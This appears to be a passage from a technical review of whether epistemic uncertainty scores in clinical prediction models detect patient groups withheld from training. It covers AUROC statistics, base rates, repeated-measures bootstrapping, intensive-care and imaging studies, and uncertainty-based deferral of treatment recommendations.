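Welch's t-test divides the difference between the two groups' averages by its standard error, without assuming equal variances. For the eight scores, the averages are 2.5 and 4.25 and the standard error is 1.01, so t is 1.73. Epistemic scores often have a long upper tail, so a few patients with extreme scores can change an average a lot.

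The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the groups' cumulative shares. In the example, this gap is 0.5, because all the familiar scores but only half of the OOD scores are 4 or lower. The usual two-sided test does not require either group to score higher. If half of a withheld group had very high scores and the other half very low ones, the AUROC could be 0.5 even though this test showed a clear difference. That result would not support the hypothesis in step 1, but it would be worth finding out which patients had the high scores.

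A permutation test works with any statistic. It shuffles the labels "familiar" and "OOD" many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a result at least as large as the real one. With B shuffles, the p-value is (count + 1)/(B + 1). For paired data, *How do my distributions differ?* (Calignano, Perugini and colleagues, 2026) swaps the labels only within each person.

They use the reading times of 29 people for common and rare words to show how much the choice of statistic matters. A t-test found no significant difference in the averages (p = 0.16), but a permutation test based on how much the two distributions overlapped gave p = 0.008.

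*T-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* (Fagerland, 2012) shows that the Mann–Whitney test compares medians only when the two distributions have the same shape, although many guides, including the dental review, describe it as a comparison of medians. Fagerland simulated pairs of skewed groups of 1,000 people each, with equal means and medians but one standard deviation 10 percent larger than the other. Welch's test found a significant difference about 5 percent of the time, as it should when the means are equal. In one set of simulations, the Mann–Whitney test found a significant difference 99 percent of the time, because a random member of the less spread-out group scored higher in 56 percent of pairs.

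Fagerland therefore recommends t-tests for large studies that compare averages. For a warning score, the ranking of patients usually matters more than the average, so the Mann–Whitney test seems the better choice. But given his simulation, an AUROC of 0.56 does not imply a higher mean or median, so a plot of both distributions should accompany it.

### Significance and size

When there is no real difference and there are no ties, the standard error of the AUROC is approximately

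√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)),

where m and n are the numbers of patients in the two groups. With 5,000 patients in each, it is about 0.0058. An AUROC of 0.53 is then 0.03/0.0058, or about 5.2, standard errors above chance. The one-sided p-value is about one in ten million, although an OOD patient scores higher than a familiar one in only 53 of every 100 pairs.

The next table shows what different AUROCs mean for individual patients if the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. The last column uses a threshold that flags 10 percent of familiar patients.

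| AUROC | Difference in averages (standard deviations) | Overlap of the distributions | OOD patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.11 | 96% | 12% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 55% | 46% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 36% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 24% | 85% |

At an AUROC of 0.53, the warning flags 12 percent of OOD patients and 10 percent of everyone else, which makes it almost useless. A confidence interval shows this more clearly than a p-value. With 5,000 patients per group, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.54, which excludes chance but also any AUROC that would help a doctor. If the developer decided in advance that only an AUROC above 0.75 would be useful, the lower end of the interval should exceed that threshold.

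The ratio of average scores is a less reliable effect size than AUROC. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) compared three epistemic scores on adults in intensive care and on newborns, who were left out of the training data. The score with the highest ratio between the groups' averages, 1.71, had the lowest AUROC, 0.78. Its values were mostly near zero in both groups, with a long upper tail in each.

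### From a score to a warning

A doctor who sees a warning wants to know how likely it is that the patient really is unfamiliar. This depends on how common such patients are. Suppose 2 percent of patients are OOD, and a threshold flags 40 percent of them and 10 percent of the rest. Among 10,000 patients:

| | Patients | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OOD | 200 | 80 |
| Familiar | 9,800 | 980 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,060 |

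Only 80 of the 1,060 flagged patients, about 7.5 percent, are OOD. With the same threshold, 80 percent of flagged patients would be OOD if the test set had equal numbers of OOD and familiar patients. The AUROC does not depend on the share of OOD patients in the test set, so it can't show that most flagged patients are familiar when OOD patients are rare.

If the scores are normally distributed, these flagging rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.77. With a threshold high enough to flag only 1 percent of familiar patients, about one warning in six would be correct, but the test would miss 90 percent of the OOD patients. False alarms make up a smaller share of warnings when the OOD group is larger. At the hospital with the age rule, where a tenth of patients are over 80, about 31 percent of warnings would be correct at the original flagging rates.

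*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision–recall curve when OOD cases are rare. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD patients who are flagged. An uninformative score has an expected area roughly equal to the share of OOD patients, here 0.02, compared with 0.5 for the area under the ROC curve. The precision–recall area reflects clinical use only if the test set has a realistic share of OOD patients.

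Choosing the threshold that best separates familiar patients from the withheld group makes the warning look better than it is, because in practice nobody knows which unfamiliar patients will arrive. Choosing dropout rates, length scales or prior variances based on out-of-distribution results causes the same problem. In a related setting, *Fallopian Tube Cytology for Exploratory Detection of Adnexal Malignancy* rightly makes no claim of independent validation, because its thresholds came from the same patients as its accuracy figures.

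The simplest remedy is to set the threshold using only familiar patients, for example at the score that 10 percent of them exceed. Teichmann, Datar and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Integrating Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation into the Radiotherapy Workflow*, did something similar with software that outlines organs on pelvic scans. They removed 13 patients with hip implants from the training data and trained eight networks on the remaining scans, using each scan to train exactly four networks. The other four networks, which had not seen that scan, then scored it. The researchers set the threshold from the distribution of these scores, without using any OOD scans.

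The threshold flagged 12 of the 13 implant patients and 1 of the 20 familiar patients. These results are good, but the groups are small, so the exact 95 percent interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.1 to 25 percent. If 2 percent of patients had implants and the threshold flagged 92 percent of them, from about 7 to 94 percent of its warnings could be correct.

A developer who wants to tune on OOD data can tune on some withheld groups and test on others. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) argue that a reliable method has to generalize to new sources of anomalies, so they tested on many kinds, including different scanners, diseases and parts of the body. With a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar scans, random guessing would also accept 95 percent of OOD scans. The best existing method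 still accepted 31 percent of OOD scans on average, and a simple comparison of brightness histograms accepted 25 percent.

Both imaging studies concern unfamiliar patients in general, but tests on never-treated groups also need a simple baseline. Two candidates are an estimated propensity score and the distance to the nearest treated patient. If either detects the withheld group as well as the model's epistemic uncertainty does, the hospital may not need an ensemble or a Gaussian process to produce the warning.

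A developer can tune the uncertainty estimate on some never-treated groups listed in advance, but should test it on groups that played no part in the tuning. Epistemic uncertainty is most useful for detecting never-treated groups that nobody has noticed, because a simple rule can flag the ones already listed.

### Repeated visits, training runs and several groups

Most of these tests assume that each score comes from a different patient. If 1,000 scores come from 200 patients with five visits each, they contain less information than scores from 1,000 different patients would.

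Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, tested bootstrap intervals for the AUROC in simulations based on a blood test for pigs. A bootstrap draws many new data sets from the original one, with replacement, and uses the variation between them to form an interval. Each simulation had 100 animals with six measurements each. When almost all the variation was between animals, drawing single measurements gave 95 percent intervals that contained the true AUROC as little as 55 percent of the time. Drawing whole animals, with all their measurements, raised this to 94 percent and made the intervals about 2.4 times as wide.

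The remedy for hospital records is therefore to draw whole patients. In a permutation test, the labels should likewise move with whole patients.

Repeated predictions for one patient create the same problem as repeated visits. Starshinova, Sabirova and colleagues (2026) repeated their cross-validation ten times on 71 patients with rheumatic diseases, only nine of whom had a positive test, in *Machine-Learning-Assisted Risk Stratification for Tuberculosis Infection*. They resampled whole patients in their bootstrap, and the interval for an AUROC of 0.67 ran from 0.52 to 0.82.

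Repeated visits can also bias the AUROC itself. If a patient's first visit is in the training data and the second is in the test set, the model was trained on an almost identical case. This makes uncertainty for familiar patients too low and the AUROC too high. Splitting the data by patient prevents this. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did so in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, using records of children at Ugandan epilepsy clinics, where one group of 332 patients had made 1,040 visits.

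Results also vary between training runs, sometimes widely. Toure and Stephens trained their network five times for the comparison of adults and newborns. The AUROC for mutual information had a standard deviation of 0.004 across runs. For a score based only on the predicted probability of death, the AUROC averaged 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.074, so a single run could easily have given 0.67 or 0.81.

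Runs on the same patients should not be pooled into one test as if each run had new patients. With an AUROC of 0.53 and 5,000 patients per group, pooling five runs would move the result from 5.2 to 11.6 standard errors above 0.5, with no added patients. Toure and Stephens pooled their five runs to test a measure of how lopsided the model's sampled predictions were. The median was 0.032 for adults and 0.046 for newborns, a difference they call "practically small", but the Mann–Whitney p-value was about 10⁻³⁰⁰.

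It is better to calculate one AUROC per run and report the average and the spread. The interval should account for variation across patients if the claim is about a single finished model, and across runs as well if it is about a training method. Averaging each patient's predictions across runs before scoring them is also legitimate, but it tests an ensemble of the five models rather than the single model a hospital might use.

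Testing several groups raises the chance of a false positive. If a developer tests ten groups at the 5 percent level and none differs, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, when the tests are independent. One remedy is to name a single main group in advance. Another is Holm's method, which compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Trying several tests on the same group and keeping the smallest p-value also raises the chance of a false positive. In Fagerland's simulations with 1,000 people per group, the Mann–Whitney test gave a smaller p-value than the t-test more than 80 percent of the time.

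### Groups that are rare or hard to predict

Even a large, reliable difference in uncertainty may not come from the missing treatment data. Patients over 80 may have less predictable outcomes than younger patients, and some models' epistemic scores rise with noise, as they did for Blattmann and colleagues' ensemble.

Toure and Stephens show one way to check a model for this. They randomly replaced 10 to 50 percent of the training labels in sets of photographs, retrained the networks, and measured how much each kind of uncertainty changed on clean test images. When they trained the whole network on one of these sets, mutual information changed by at most 0.04 percent for every 1 percent rise in aleatoric uncertainty. When they kept the main part of a network from an earlier task and trained only a Bayesian output layer, mutual information changed by 0.7 to 1.8 percent. A hospital that adds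 such a layer to an existing network should run this check before trusting a high mutual information score. The experiment used photographs and random errors, so it may not predict how a model will respond to patients who really are less predictable.

Rarity could also explain the higher uncertainty. A group that makes up a tenth of the records will usually have more uncertain predictions than the majority, even if many of its members received the drug. A useful control is an equally rare group whose outcomes are equally hard to predict but whose treated patients remain in the training data. At the second hospital, this could be 400 patients with kidney disease whose death rate is similar to that of the over-80s. If uncertainty is just as high for them, the score probably reflects rarity or noise.

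It can be hard to find a group that matches in every respect, so a stronger design uses the over-80s as their own control. The developer randomly divides the 200 treated patients over 80 into two halves and trains two models. The first model sees neither half. The second sees one half, in place of 100 treated younger patients, so that both models train on the same number of treated patients. Both then score the other half, along with the same younger test patients. The results might look like this, with each number the average standard deviation of the predicted treated risk:

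| Patients scored | Model trained without treated over-80s | Model trained with 100 of them |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or younger | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Over 80 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The difference between the age groups is 0.08 with the first model and 0.05 when treated over-80s are in the training data, so withholding them added only 0.03. A developer with only the first model might attribute the full 0.08 to the missing data. Because both models score the same patients, a signed-rank test can show whether the 0.03 is larger than chance would explain for this pair of models. Repeating the training with other seeds and random halves shows how much it varies.

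## Results when patient groups are withheld from training

Most published tests withhold whole groups of patients from training, regardless of treatment, and the model usually predicts death in intensive care. Unless stated otherwise, the results below therefore concern patients who are unfamiliar in general, as a child would be to a model trained at an adult hospital, rather than groups never given a particular treatment. Two studies selected their test groups by treatment, but they mostly scored patients by something other than epistemic uncertainty.

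### Early results in intensive care

Ruhe, Cinà and colleagues (2019) reported encouraging first results in *Bayesian Modelling in Practice*. They trained a variational network on adults in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, and measured uncertainty by the variance of the predicted risks. Among patients like those in the training data, the most uncertain fifth contributed about 20 times as much prediction error (log loss) as the most certain fifth. They then tested the network on 7,821 newborns, after replacing features that obviously identified them, such as age and weight, with averages from the training data. Uncertainty was on average about 230 percent higher for the newborns. When they withheld African American patients instead, uncertainty was 130 percent higher for that group (p < 0.0001).

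As in Toure and Stephens's comparison, a large difference in average scores doesn't guarantee a high AUROC. Suppose every familiar patient scores 1, while 90 percent of the withheld group score 1 and the other 10 percent score 14. The withheld group's average is 2.3, which is 130 percent higher than the familiar patients' average, but the AUROC is only 0.55.

Meijerink and colleagues did calculate AUROCs, using 21,139 adult stays from the same database. They withheld 13 groups, one at a time: two types of admission, both sexes, four ethnic groups and five kinds of diagnosis. They compared a variational autoencoder with an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout and a set of logistic regressions. An autoencoder compresses a patient's record and then tries to reconstruct it. A large error suggests that the record is unlike the training data. The autoencoder doesn't predict death, so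 its error doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty about the outcome.

The autoencoder's AUROC was above 0.5 for every group, though sometimes only slightly. The other three methods had AUROCs close to 0.5 for most groups. Compared with familiar patients, they gave clearly higher uncertainty to emergency admissions but lower uncertainty to elective (planned) admissions.

The result for elective patients may reflect their low death rate more than their absence from the training data. The score was the entropy of the average prediction, which combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and only 3.4 percent of elective patients died, compared with 14.8 percent of emergency patients. A model trained without planned admissions can still predict survival for these patients with high confidence, and usually be right. Using the variance of the predicted risks instead wouldn't remove this problem,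 because that variance can't exceed the total variance, p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average predicted risk. This limit is 0.25 when the average risk is 50 percent but only about 0.03 when it is 3 percent.

The low scores didn't worry Meijerink and colleagues much, because the models still ranked elective patients' risks well. The models ranked emergency patients' risks less well, but their uncertainty was higher for those patients. Failing to flag some unfamiliar groups arguably doesn't matter if uncertainty is high wherever predictions are poor. However, the next study found a group with poor predictions but without high uncertainty.

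### Why emergency admissions were the dangerous case

Ulmer and colleagues used the same 21,139 stays and added 38,072 from eICU, a database covering many American hospitals. Their models used the first 48 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. They tested single networks, Monte Carlo dropout, a variational network and three kinds of ensemble. They also tested two methods that model the records themselves, an autoencoder and a form of principal component analysis. Most of the networks predicted death about equally well, with an AUROC near 0.85. The variational network had an AUROC of only 0.63 on MIMIC-III and 0.61 on eICU.

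The study measured how unusual each withheld group was by counting how many of 588 inputs differed between that group and the remaining patients (Welch's t-test, p < 0.01). The table shows some of the MIMIC-III groups. The third column gives the ordinary ensemble's AUROC for predicting death in each group when that group was withheld from training.

| Withheld group | Inputs that differed | AUROC for predicting death | Did uncertainty flag the group? |
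|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 70% | 0.36 | Yes |
| Elective admissions | 64% | 0.88 | No |
| Emergency admissions | 59% | 0.74 | No |
| Acute kidney failure | 57% | 0.78 | No |
| Black patients | 51% | 0.85 | No |
| Men | 30% | 0.85 | No |

Newborns were the only group that the methods detected convincingly. A warning would have been valuable for this group, because the ensemble's AUROC of 0.36 means that it tended to give higher risks to newborns who survived than to those who died. The autoencoder and the principal component analysis also detected the other groups poorly, though not as poorly as the networks did.

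Failing to flag elective admissions would have done little harm, since the predictions for them were good. It was more dangerous for emergency admissions, because the predictions got worse and the uncertainty scores were barely better than guessing at identifying these patients. A hospital whose model had been trained only on elective admissions would get confident but less accurate predictions for its emergency patients. Ulmer and colleagues point out that staff would have to treat several such patients before they could notice the decline, and the wrong predictions might already have caused harm by then.

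The small training set complicates this result. Emergency admissions make up 87 percent of the stays, so withholding them leaves 2,840 elective stays with roughly 97 deaths, and some of those stays went into the validation and test sets. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from having so few deaths to learn from. With so few, a good epistemic score should be high for everyone, including the elective patients in the test set. The AUROC only compares the two groups, so it can't show whether the scores were high overall. Even if they were, a threshold set on those elective patients would also be high and would still miss most of the emergencies.

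Using records from the same hospital, Meijerink and colleagues found that emergency admissions were the easiest group to detect, and it's hard to explain why. The two studies used different inputs and networks, and Meijerink and colleagues gave deaths extra weight in training, but neither study shows which difference mattered. We would therefore not assume that either result carries over to another hospital's model.

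In one of two further tests, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied a single input by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this for 100 different inputs. For most networks, the AUROC fell as the factor grew, ending well below 0.5. The exceptions were the anchored ensemble, the variational network and the two methods that model the records. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that the variational network did well mainly because it had not fitted the training data properly.

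In the other test, they trained on one database and treated the whole of the other as OOD. The two sets of records barely overlapped when plotted together, yet most of the networks failed to tell them apart. The anchored ensemble and the variational network did well when trained on MIMIC-III and tested on eICU, but not the other way round. Here too, failing to flag the OOD records would have been mostly harmless, because most of the networks predicted death in the other database with an AUROC of about 0.87, and a perfect OOD detector would have rejected all of those predictions.

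### Altered records, later months and new laboratories

More recent studies report better results, though mostly for larger or more artificial changes. In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025) compared an ensemble of eight transformers with four versions of SNGP, a method whose uncertainty is meant to grow with distance from the training data. Both approaches predicted death in MIMIC-III equally well (AUROC 0.86). The researchers created out-of-distribution patients by replacing some or all of the entries in real records with random numbers or entries from other patients. They set the uncertainty threshold to flag 30 percent of familiar patients.

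| Replacement entries | Missed by the ensemble | Missed by SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Entries from other patients | 33.7% | 22.3% |

A score unrelated to the changes would have missed 70 percent, so both methods did better than chance even in the harder test. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the second row would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.75 for the ensemble and 0.82 for SNGP. The ensemble also missed some patients with random numbers in more than half of their entries.

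Lindenmeyer and colleagues give several possible reasons why SNGP still missed more than a fifth of the swapped records. Much of the data consists of repeated heart rates and blood pressures, so swapping a few of them changes little. Also, neither the transformer's attention layers nor the step that averages all the entries into one description preserves distances between patients. The study supports choosing SNGP over an ordinary ensemble, but a record made from two patients' data may contain combinations that never occur in a real record. Lindenmeyer and colleagues say it is unknown how relevant such records are to real patients.

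Patients can also become unfamiliar over time. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) describes a network that its developers updated with quarterly batches of Mexican COVID-19 records. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and flagged any later prediction whose uncertainty exceeded the 95th percentile for the training period. Accuracy on the unflagged patients hardly changed over time, and the flagged patients accounted for most of the errors. The flags are useful for deciding which predictions a doctor should review. But the study withheld no group, so the flagged patients may have been hard to predict rather than unfamiliar.

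In *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, Iversen, Renard and Baum (2026) predict how strongly a drug acts on cancer cells from the drug's chemical structure and the activity of about 2,000 genes in the cells. This task is closer to treatment decisions. They trained seven kinds of model on CTRPv2, a large laboratory screen, and tested them on three sets of unfamiliar samples.

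The first set came from another screen, GDSC, but with gene activity measured by the same technology as in training. Uncertainty was only a weak signal for these samples, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The signal was stronger for the second set, which consisted of cells taken directly from leukaemia patients and tested in a different laboratory. It was strongest for the third set, which consisted of the same GDSC samples as the first but with gene activity measured by an older technology. The change in measurement technology was therefore easier to detect than the difference between the cells in the two screens. Prediction errors rose with uncertainty.

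The leukaemia patient samples may have had high uncertainty partly because leukaemia is hard to predict, and not only because they differ from the training data. When Iversen and colleagues trained an ensemble on GDSC, leukaemia and lymphoma cell lines had some of the highest uncertainties, even though the training data contained plenty of them. As a control, the patient samples should be compared only with leukaemia cell lines from the training screen, which would help to separate these two explanations.

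Single networks that estimate the noise in each outcome ranked errors well on familiar data but responded little to the shifts, while Monte Carlo dropout responded to the shifts but ranked errors poorly. In Paplhám and colleagues' tests on photographs, too, a score that was good at one of these tasks could be poor at the other. An ensemble of ten noise-estimating networks did both well. On familiar data, the mean squared error of its most confident 10 percent of predictions was 64 percent lower than that of the full set.

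All three tests used unfamiliar cells and drugs that were already in the training data. Iversen and colleagues left out unseen drugs because current models predict their effects poorly.

### Two contrasting results from medical scans

Adams and Elhabian (2023), in *Benchmarking Scalable Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Organ Segmentation*, tested eight methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty on software that outlines the pancreas and its tumours on CT scans. They withheld the 50 scans with the largest tumours relative to the pancreas and trained on part of the remaining 231. If epistemic uncertainty reflected unfamiliar anatomy, it should have risen with relative tumour size. As with the emergency admissions, it hardly rose even though performance got worse. Relative tumour size had a correlation of between −0.04 and 0.11 with uncertainty for all eight methods, and of between 0.34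 and 0.48 with actual error for seven of them.

By contrast, van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026) reported perfect separation in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*. They used Monte Carlo dropout in a network that outlines the prostate and nearby organs on MRI scans. The average mutual information was higher for each of the ten OOD scans than for any of the 65 familiar ones. The network's outlines were also much worse on the OOD scans. For the prostate, their overlap with hand-drawn outlines (the Dice score) was 86 percent on familiar scans and 65 percent on OOD scans.

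The ten OOD scans came from healthy volunteers and used a different type of MRI sequence, which changes the contrast of the whole image. The in-distribution scans came from cancer patients who had followed a drinking schedule that enlarged their bladders. Van Lente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of scan type from that of anatomy. The pancreas study seems more relevant to patients who differ in one clinically important way but whose data otherwise look normal.

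### Studies that withheld patients by treatment

We found no study that removed only the treated members of a patient group from the training data and then tested whether epistemic uncertainty about the group's outcomes under treatment was higher. The infant-health experiment by Jesson and colleagues involves treatment effects, but it uses uncertainty to decide when to withhold a recommendation. Two other studies come close to this test.

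Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, kept patients on certain treatments out of the training data. They used records from an intensive care unit in Amsterdam, and their intended model would predict death or readmission within seven days of discharge. Patients who still needed intensive treatment were not eligible for discharge, so they could serve as out-of-distribution groups. One group was on ventilators and another was on continuous blood filtration for kidney failure. Two more groups had received norepinephrine or enoximone, drugs that support the circulation, in the previous 24 hours.

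Because Ulmer and colleagues had reported discouraging results, the researchers mostly tested methods that estimate how common a record is without predicting any outcome. The best was a normalizing flow, which learns to transform the training records into a normal distribution and gives a high score to records that fit it badly. It detected the patients on either drug with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. Most of the methods also gave higher scores to the patients on ventilators or blood filtration, based on other measurements, since no input recorded either treatment directly.

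These results are strong for a withheld therapy, but they don't carry over to the hospital with the age rule. Patients on a ventilator are usually sicker than others, and the treatment itself changes some of their measurements. In a separate test, the flow also separated patients four or five days from discharge almost perfectly from those on their last day, so it responds to how ill patients are. A doctor asks about the 85-year-old before giving the drug, when the record doesn't show the drug or its effects, so a score based only on that record would be the same whether the question was about treating the patient or not.

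The only method related to epistemic uncertainty was the deterministic uncertainty estimator, which combines a neural network with a Gaussian process, much as SNGP does. It was also the only method whose AUROC did not rise as Zadorozhny and colleagues increased the number of days before discharge.

The patient groups in the second study nearly match the ones this report is about. Lu and Ishwaran (2026), in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, analysed 6,142 patients who had surgery for one type of oesophageal cancer. Surgeons remove lymph nodes during this operation, and the number varies widely. Among patients with deeply invasive tumours that had spread to the lymph nodes, Lu and Ishwaran withheld from training those who had at least a certain number of nodes removed. They repeated this for every cutoff from 0 to 30.

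If the cutoff is 20 and the treatment is defined as removing 20 or more nodes, the training data include patients with advanced tumours who had fewer nodes removed and patients with other tumours who had 20 or more removed, but no patients with advanced tumours who had 20 or more removed. This deliberately creates a group that is never treated in the training data. At a cutoff of 0, all patients with advanced tumours are missing from the training data.

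Lu and Ishwaran trained a random forest to predict survival and used its rules to find training patients similar to each new patient. Their score is the new patient's average distance from those training patients, counting only variables that help predict survival, and is not a measure of epistemic uncertainty. They expressed it as a percentile, with 100 as the most unusual.

The average score of the withheld patients fell as the cutoff rose. It dropped below the 95th percentile at a cutoff of about 3 for patients with one to six cancerous nodes, and at about 30 for those with seven or more. Lu and Ishwaran take this as support for removing around 30 nodes when surgeons suspect a deeply invasive tumour, which agrees with earlier survival analyses of the same registry.

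We don't think the scores support that advice. Raising the cutoff from 0 to 20 returns to the training data every patient with an advanced tumour who had fewer than 20 nodes removed. The patients still withheld then have many more close matches, so their scores should fall even if removing more nodes has no benefit. A low score means only that similar patients are in the data, whether or not the operation helped them. For never-treated groups, the fall is a problem, because this score became less able to flag the withheld patients once the training data included similar patients who had not received the treatment.

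Drug screens would allow a cleaner test, because the true responses withheld from training are on record and no doctor chose which cells got the drug. In the GDSC data that Iversen and colleagues used, laboratories had measured about 86 percent of all possible pairs of 924 cell lines and 367 drugs. A researcher could remove one drug's results for every leukaemia line, keep the other drugs' results for those lines, and check whether uncertainty rises for the removed pairs.

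### What makes a group easy or hard to detect

The size of the shift explains much of the difference between these results. *Unmasking the Chameleons* shows this most clearly because it tests the same methods on large and small shifts. It uses two databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. For the large shift, the researchers trained the models on one database and took the OOD patients from the other. For smaller shifts, they split a single database by ethnicity, age or the first unit that cared for the patient. The table gives AUROCs for two methods that model the records without predicting an outcome.

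| Training data | OOD patients | Autoencoder | Normalizing flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Other database | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| eICU | Other ethnic groups | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| eICU | Younger patients | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MIMIC-IV | Other database | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| MIMIC-IV | Other first care units | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| MIMIC-IV | Younger patients | 0.57 | 0.52 |

When the training data contained only patients over 70, neither method was much better than chance at detecting younger patients. The flow did very well on the Amsterdam data, but it gave lower scores to patients from unfamiliar care units than to familiar patients. A method's success on one withheld group is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

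The number of inputs that differ significantly between two groups is a poor measure of the size of a shift, because even small differences are significant in large samples. Elective admissions in eICU differed from other patients on 81 percent of the inputs (p < 0.01), yet the methods that Ulmer and colleagues tested did not detect them. With about 6,500 elective stays and 31,500 others, a difference of only 0.04 standard deviations is enough to reach that threshold.

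Such differences help little, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a detector scores patients by their squared distance from the training average, and the inputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1.

| Inputs | Shift in the withheld group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 standard deviations | 0.86 |
| 588 | 2 standard deviations in one input | 0.53 |
| 588 | 0.05 standard deviations in 478 inputs (81%) | 0.51 |
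| 588 | 0.2 standard deviations in the same 478 | 0.65 |
| 588 | 0.5 standard deviations in the same 478 | 0.99 |

A large change in one of the 588 inputs is lost in the random variation of the others, but moderate changes in most inputs add up to a clear signal. This fits the finding that newborns and new measuring equipment were easy to detect. The numbers are only a rough guide because real inputs are correlated, and these 588 were summaries of just 14 clinical variables, such as heart rate and blood pH.

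Those 14 variables did not include age, sex or ethnicity. When Ulmer and colleagues withheld men, the models could detect them only through differences in vital signs and other bedside measurements, so a result near chance isn't surprising. Newborns, by contrast, have very different vital signs from adults. A hospital that wants a warning about a never-treated group should at least include the characteristic that defines the group among its model's inputs.

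The type of score and the type of model also matter. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, scores based on distance from the training patients generally did better than scores based on predicted probabilities. With two ordinary kinds of network trained on MIMIC-IV, some probability-based scores had AUROCs below 0.5 even for patients from the other database, but with a transformer every score was above 0.5 in that test. Lindenmeyer and colleagues' finding that SNGP did better than the ensemble also supports measuring distance.

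For never-treated groups, distance has to be measured from the treated patients. The hospital with the age rule has 400 untreated patients over 80, so an autoencoder trained on all its records would probably not flag the 85-year-old as unusual. An autoencoder trained only on treated patients could flag the age, but if age is one of several hundred inputs, the table suggests that the signal would be weak. Lu and Ishwaran reduce this problem by ignoring variables that don't help predict the outcome. As with BART, that would help only if age affected outcomes among the patients in the training data.

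## Withholding a treatment recommendation when uncertainty is high

A hospital can let the model recommend a treatment when uncertainty is low and leave the other decisions to clinicians, a practice known as deferral. It doesn't have to work out which of the high-uncertainty patients are truly unfamiliar. The rule is useful if the remaining recommendations are better than they would be if the hospital deferred the same number of patients on some other basis.

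### The rule and its first test

Jesson and colleagues proposed and tested the rule in four steps:

1. Draw many plausible models (they used 100 samples from Monte Carlo dropout) and calculate the patient's CATE under each.
2. Take the variance of these CATEs.
3. Defer if the variance is above a threshold, set so that a chosen share of the training patients would exceed it.
4. Otherwise, recommend the treatment if the predicted CATE is positive, where a higher outcome is better, and recommend against it if the CATE is negative.

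In their scoring, a wrong recommendation has a penalty of 1, and a correct recommendation or a deferral has a penalty of 0. Deferring every patient would therefore give a perfect score, so deferral rules can only be compared at the same deferral rate. In a hospital, deferral takes a clinician's time, and the clinician may be wrong. If deferral is given a penalty of 0.1 to reflect this, it is worthwhile only when the model's recommendation has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong.

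The main baseline was propensity trimming, the usual way to handle missing overlap, which drops patients whose estimated propensity score is close to 0 or 1. Jesson and colleagues designed a data set to show how trimming can fail, in which pictures of handwritten digits stood in for patients. The outcome was 0 or 1, and the treatment lowered it for odd digits and raised it for even ones.

| Digit | Treated | Untreated | Propensity score | CATE |
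|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | about 666 | about 5,334 | 0.11 | −1 |
| 2 | about 666 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each other odd digit | about 333 | about 333 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Each other even digit | about 333 | about 333 | 0.5 | +1 |

All of the twos received the treatment, whereas none of the hospital's over-80s did. The nines have a low propensity score but are so numerous that the data include twice as many treated nines as treated fours. A good rule should therefore defer the twos first and the nines last. An analyst following standard trimming guidelines might keep cases with scores between about 0.05 and 0.75, which correctly removes the twos but also starts to remove nines. As the analyst defers more cases, trimming still favours the digits with a score of 0.5 over the nines, although those digits have less data.

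When half the cases were deferred, one model's root-mean-square CATE error was 0.037 with deferral by uncertainty, 0.227 by propensity score and 0.295 at random. Wrong recommendations were rare under all three rules, at 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0 percent respectively, because the true effects of +1 and −1 are so large that an estimate can be far off and still have the right sign.

An error of 0.037 means the model must have deferred almost all the twos it was wrong about. But twos make up less than 6 percent of the data, and a precise uncertainty signal would flag them without deferring half of all cases. The task may also be easier than the hospital task. A picture of a two differs from other digits in many pixels, while a treated 85-year-old may differ from treated younger patients in a single input, which dropout's uncertainty estimate can easily miss.

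### Infants whose mothers were missing from training

The medical test used records from the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomized experiment on whether specialist home visits improve children's scores on cognitive tests. The data set has 747 children, 139 of whom received the visits, and 25 characteristics of the children and their mothers. The characteristics are real but the outcomes are simulated, which lets researchers compare each estimate with the true CATE.

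Jesson and colleagues removed all children of unmarried mothers, about half the total, from the training data but left them in the test set. They hid marital status from the models, which could therefore detect the missing group only through other characteristics. A simple regression on those characteristics predicted marital status with 75 percent accuracy. This part of the study concerns unfamiliar patients in general, because the training data included no children of unmarried mothers, treated or untreated.

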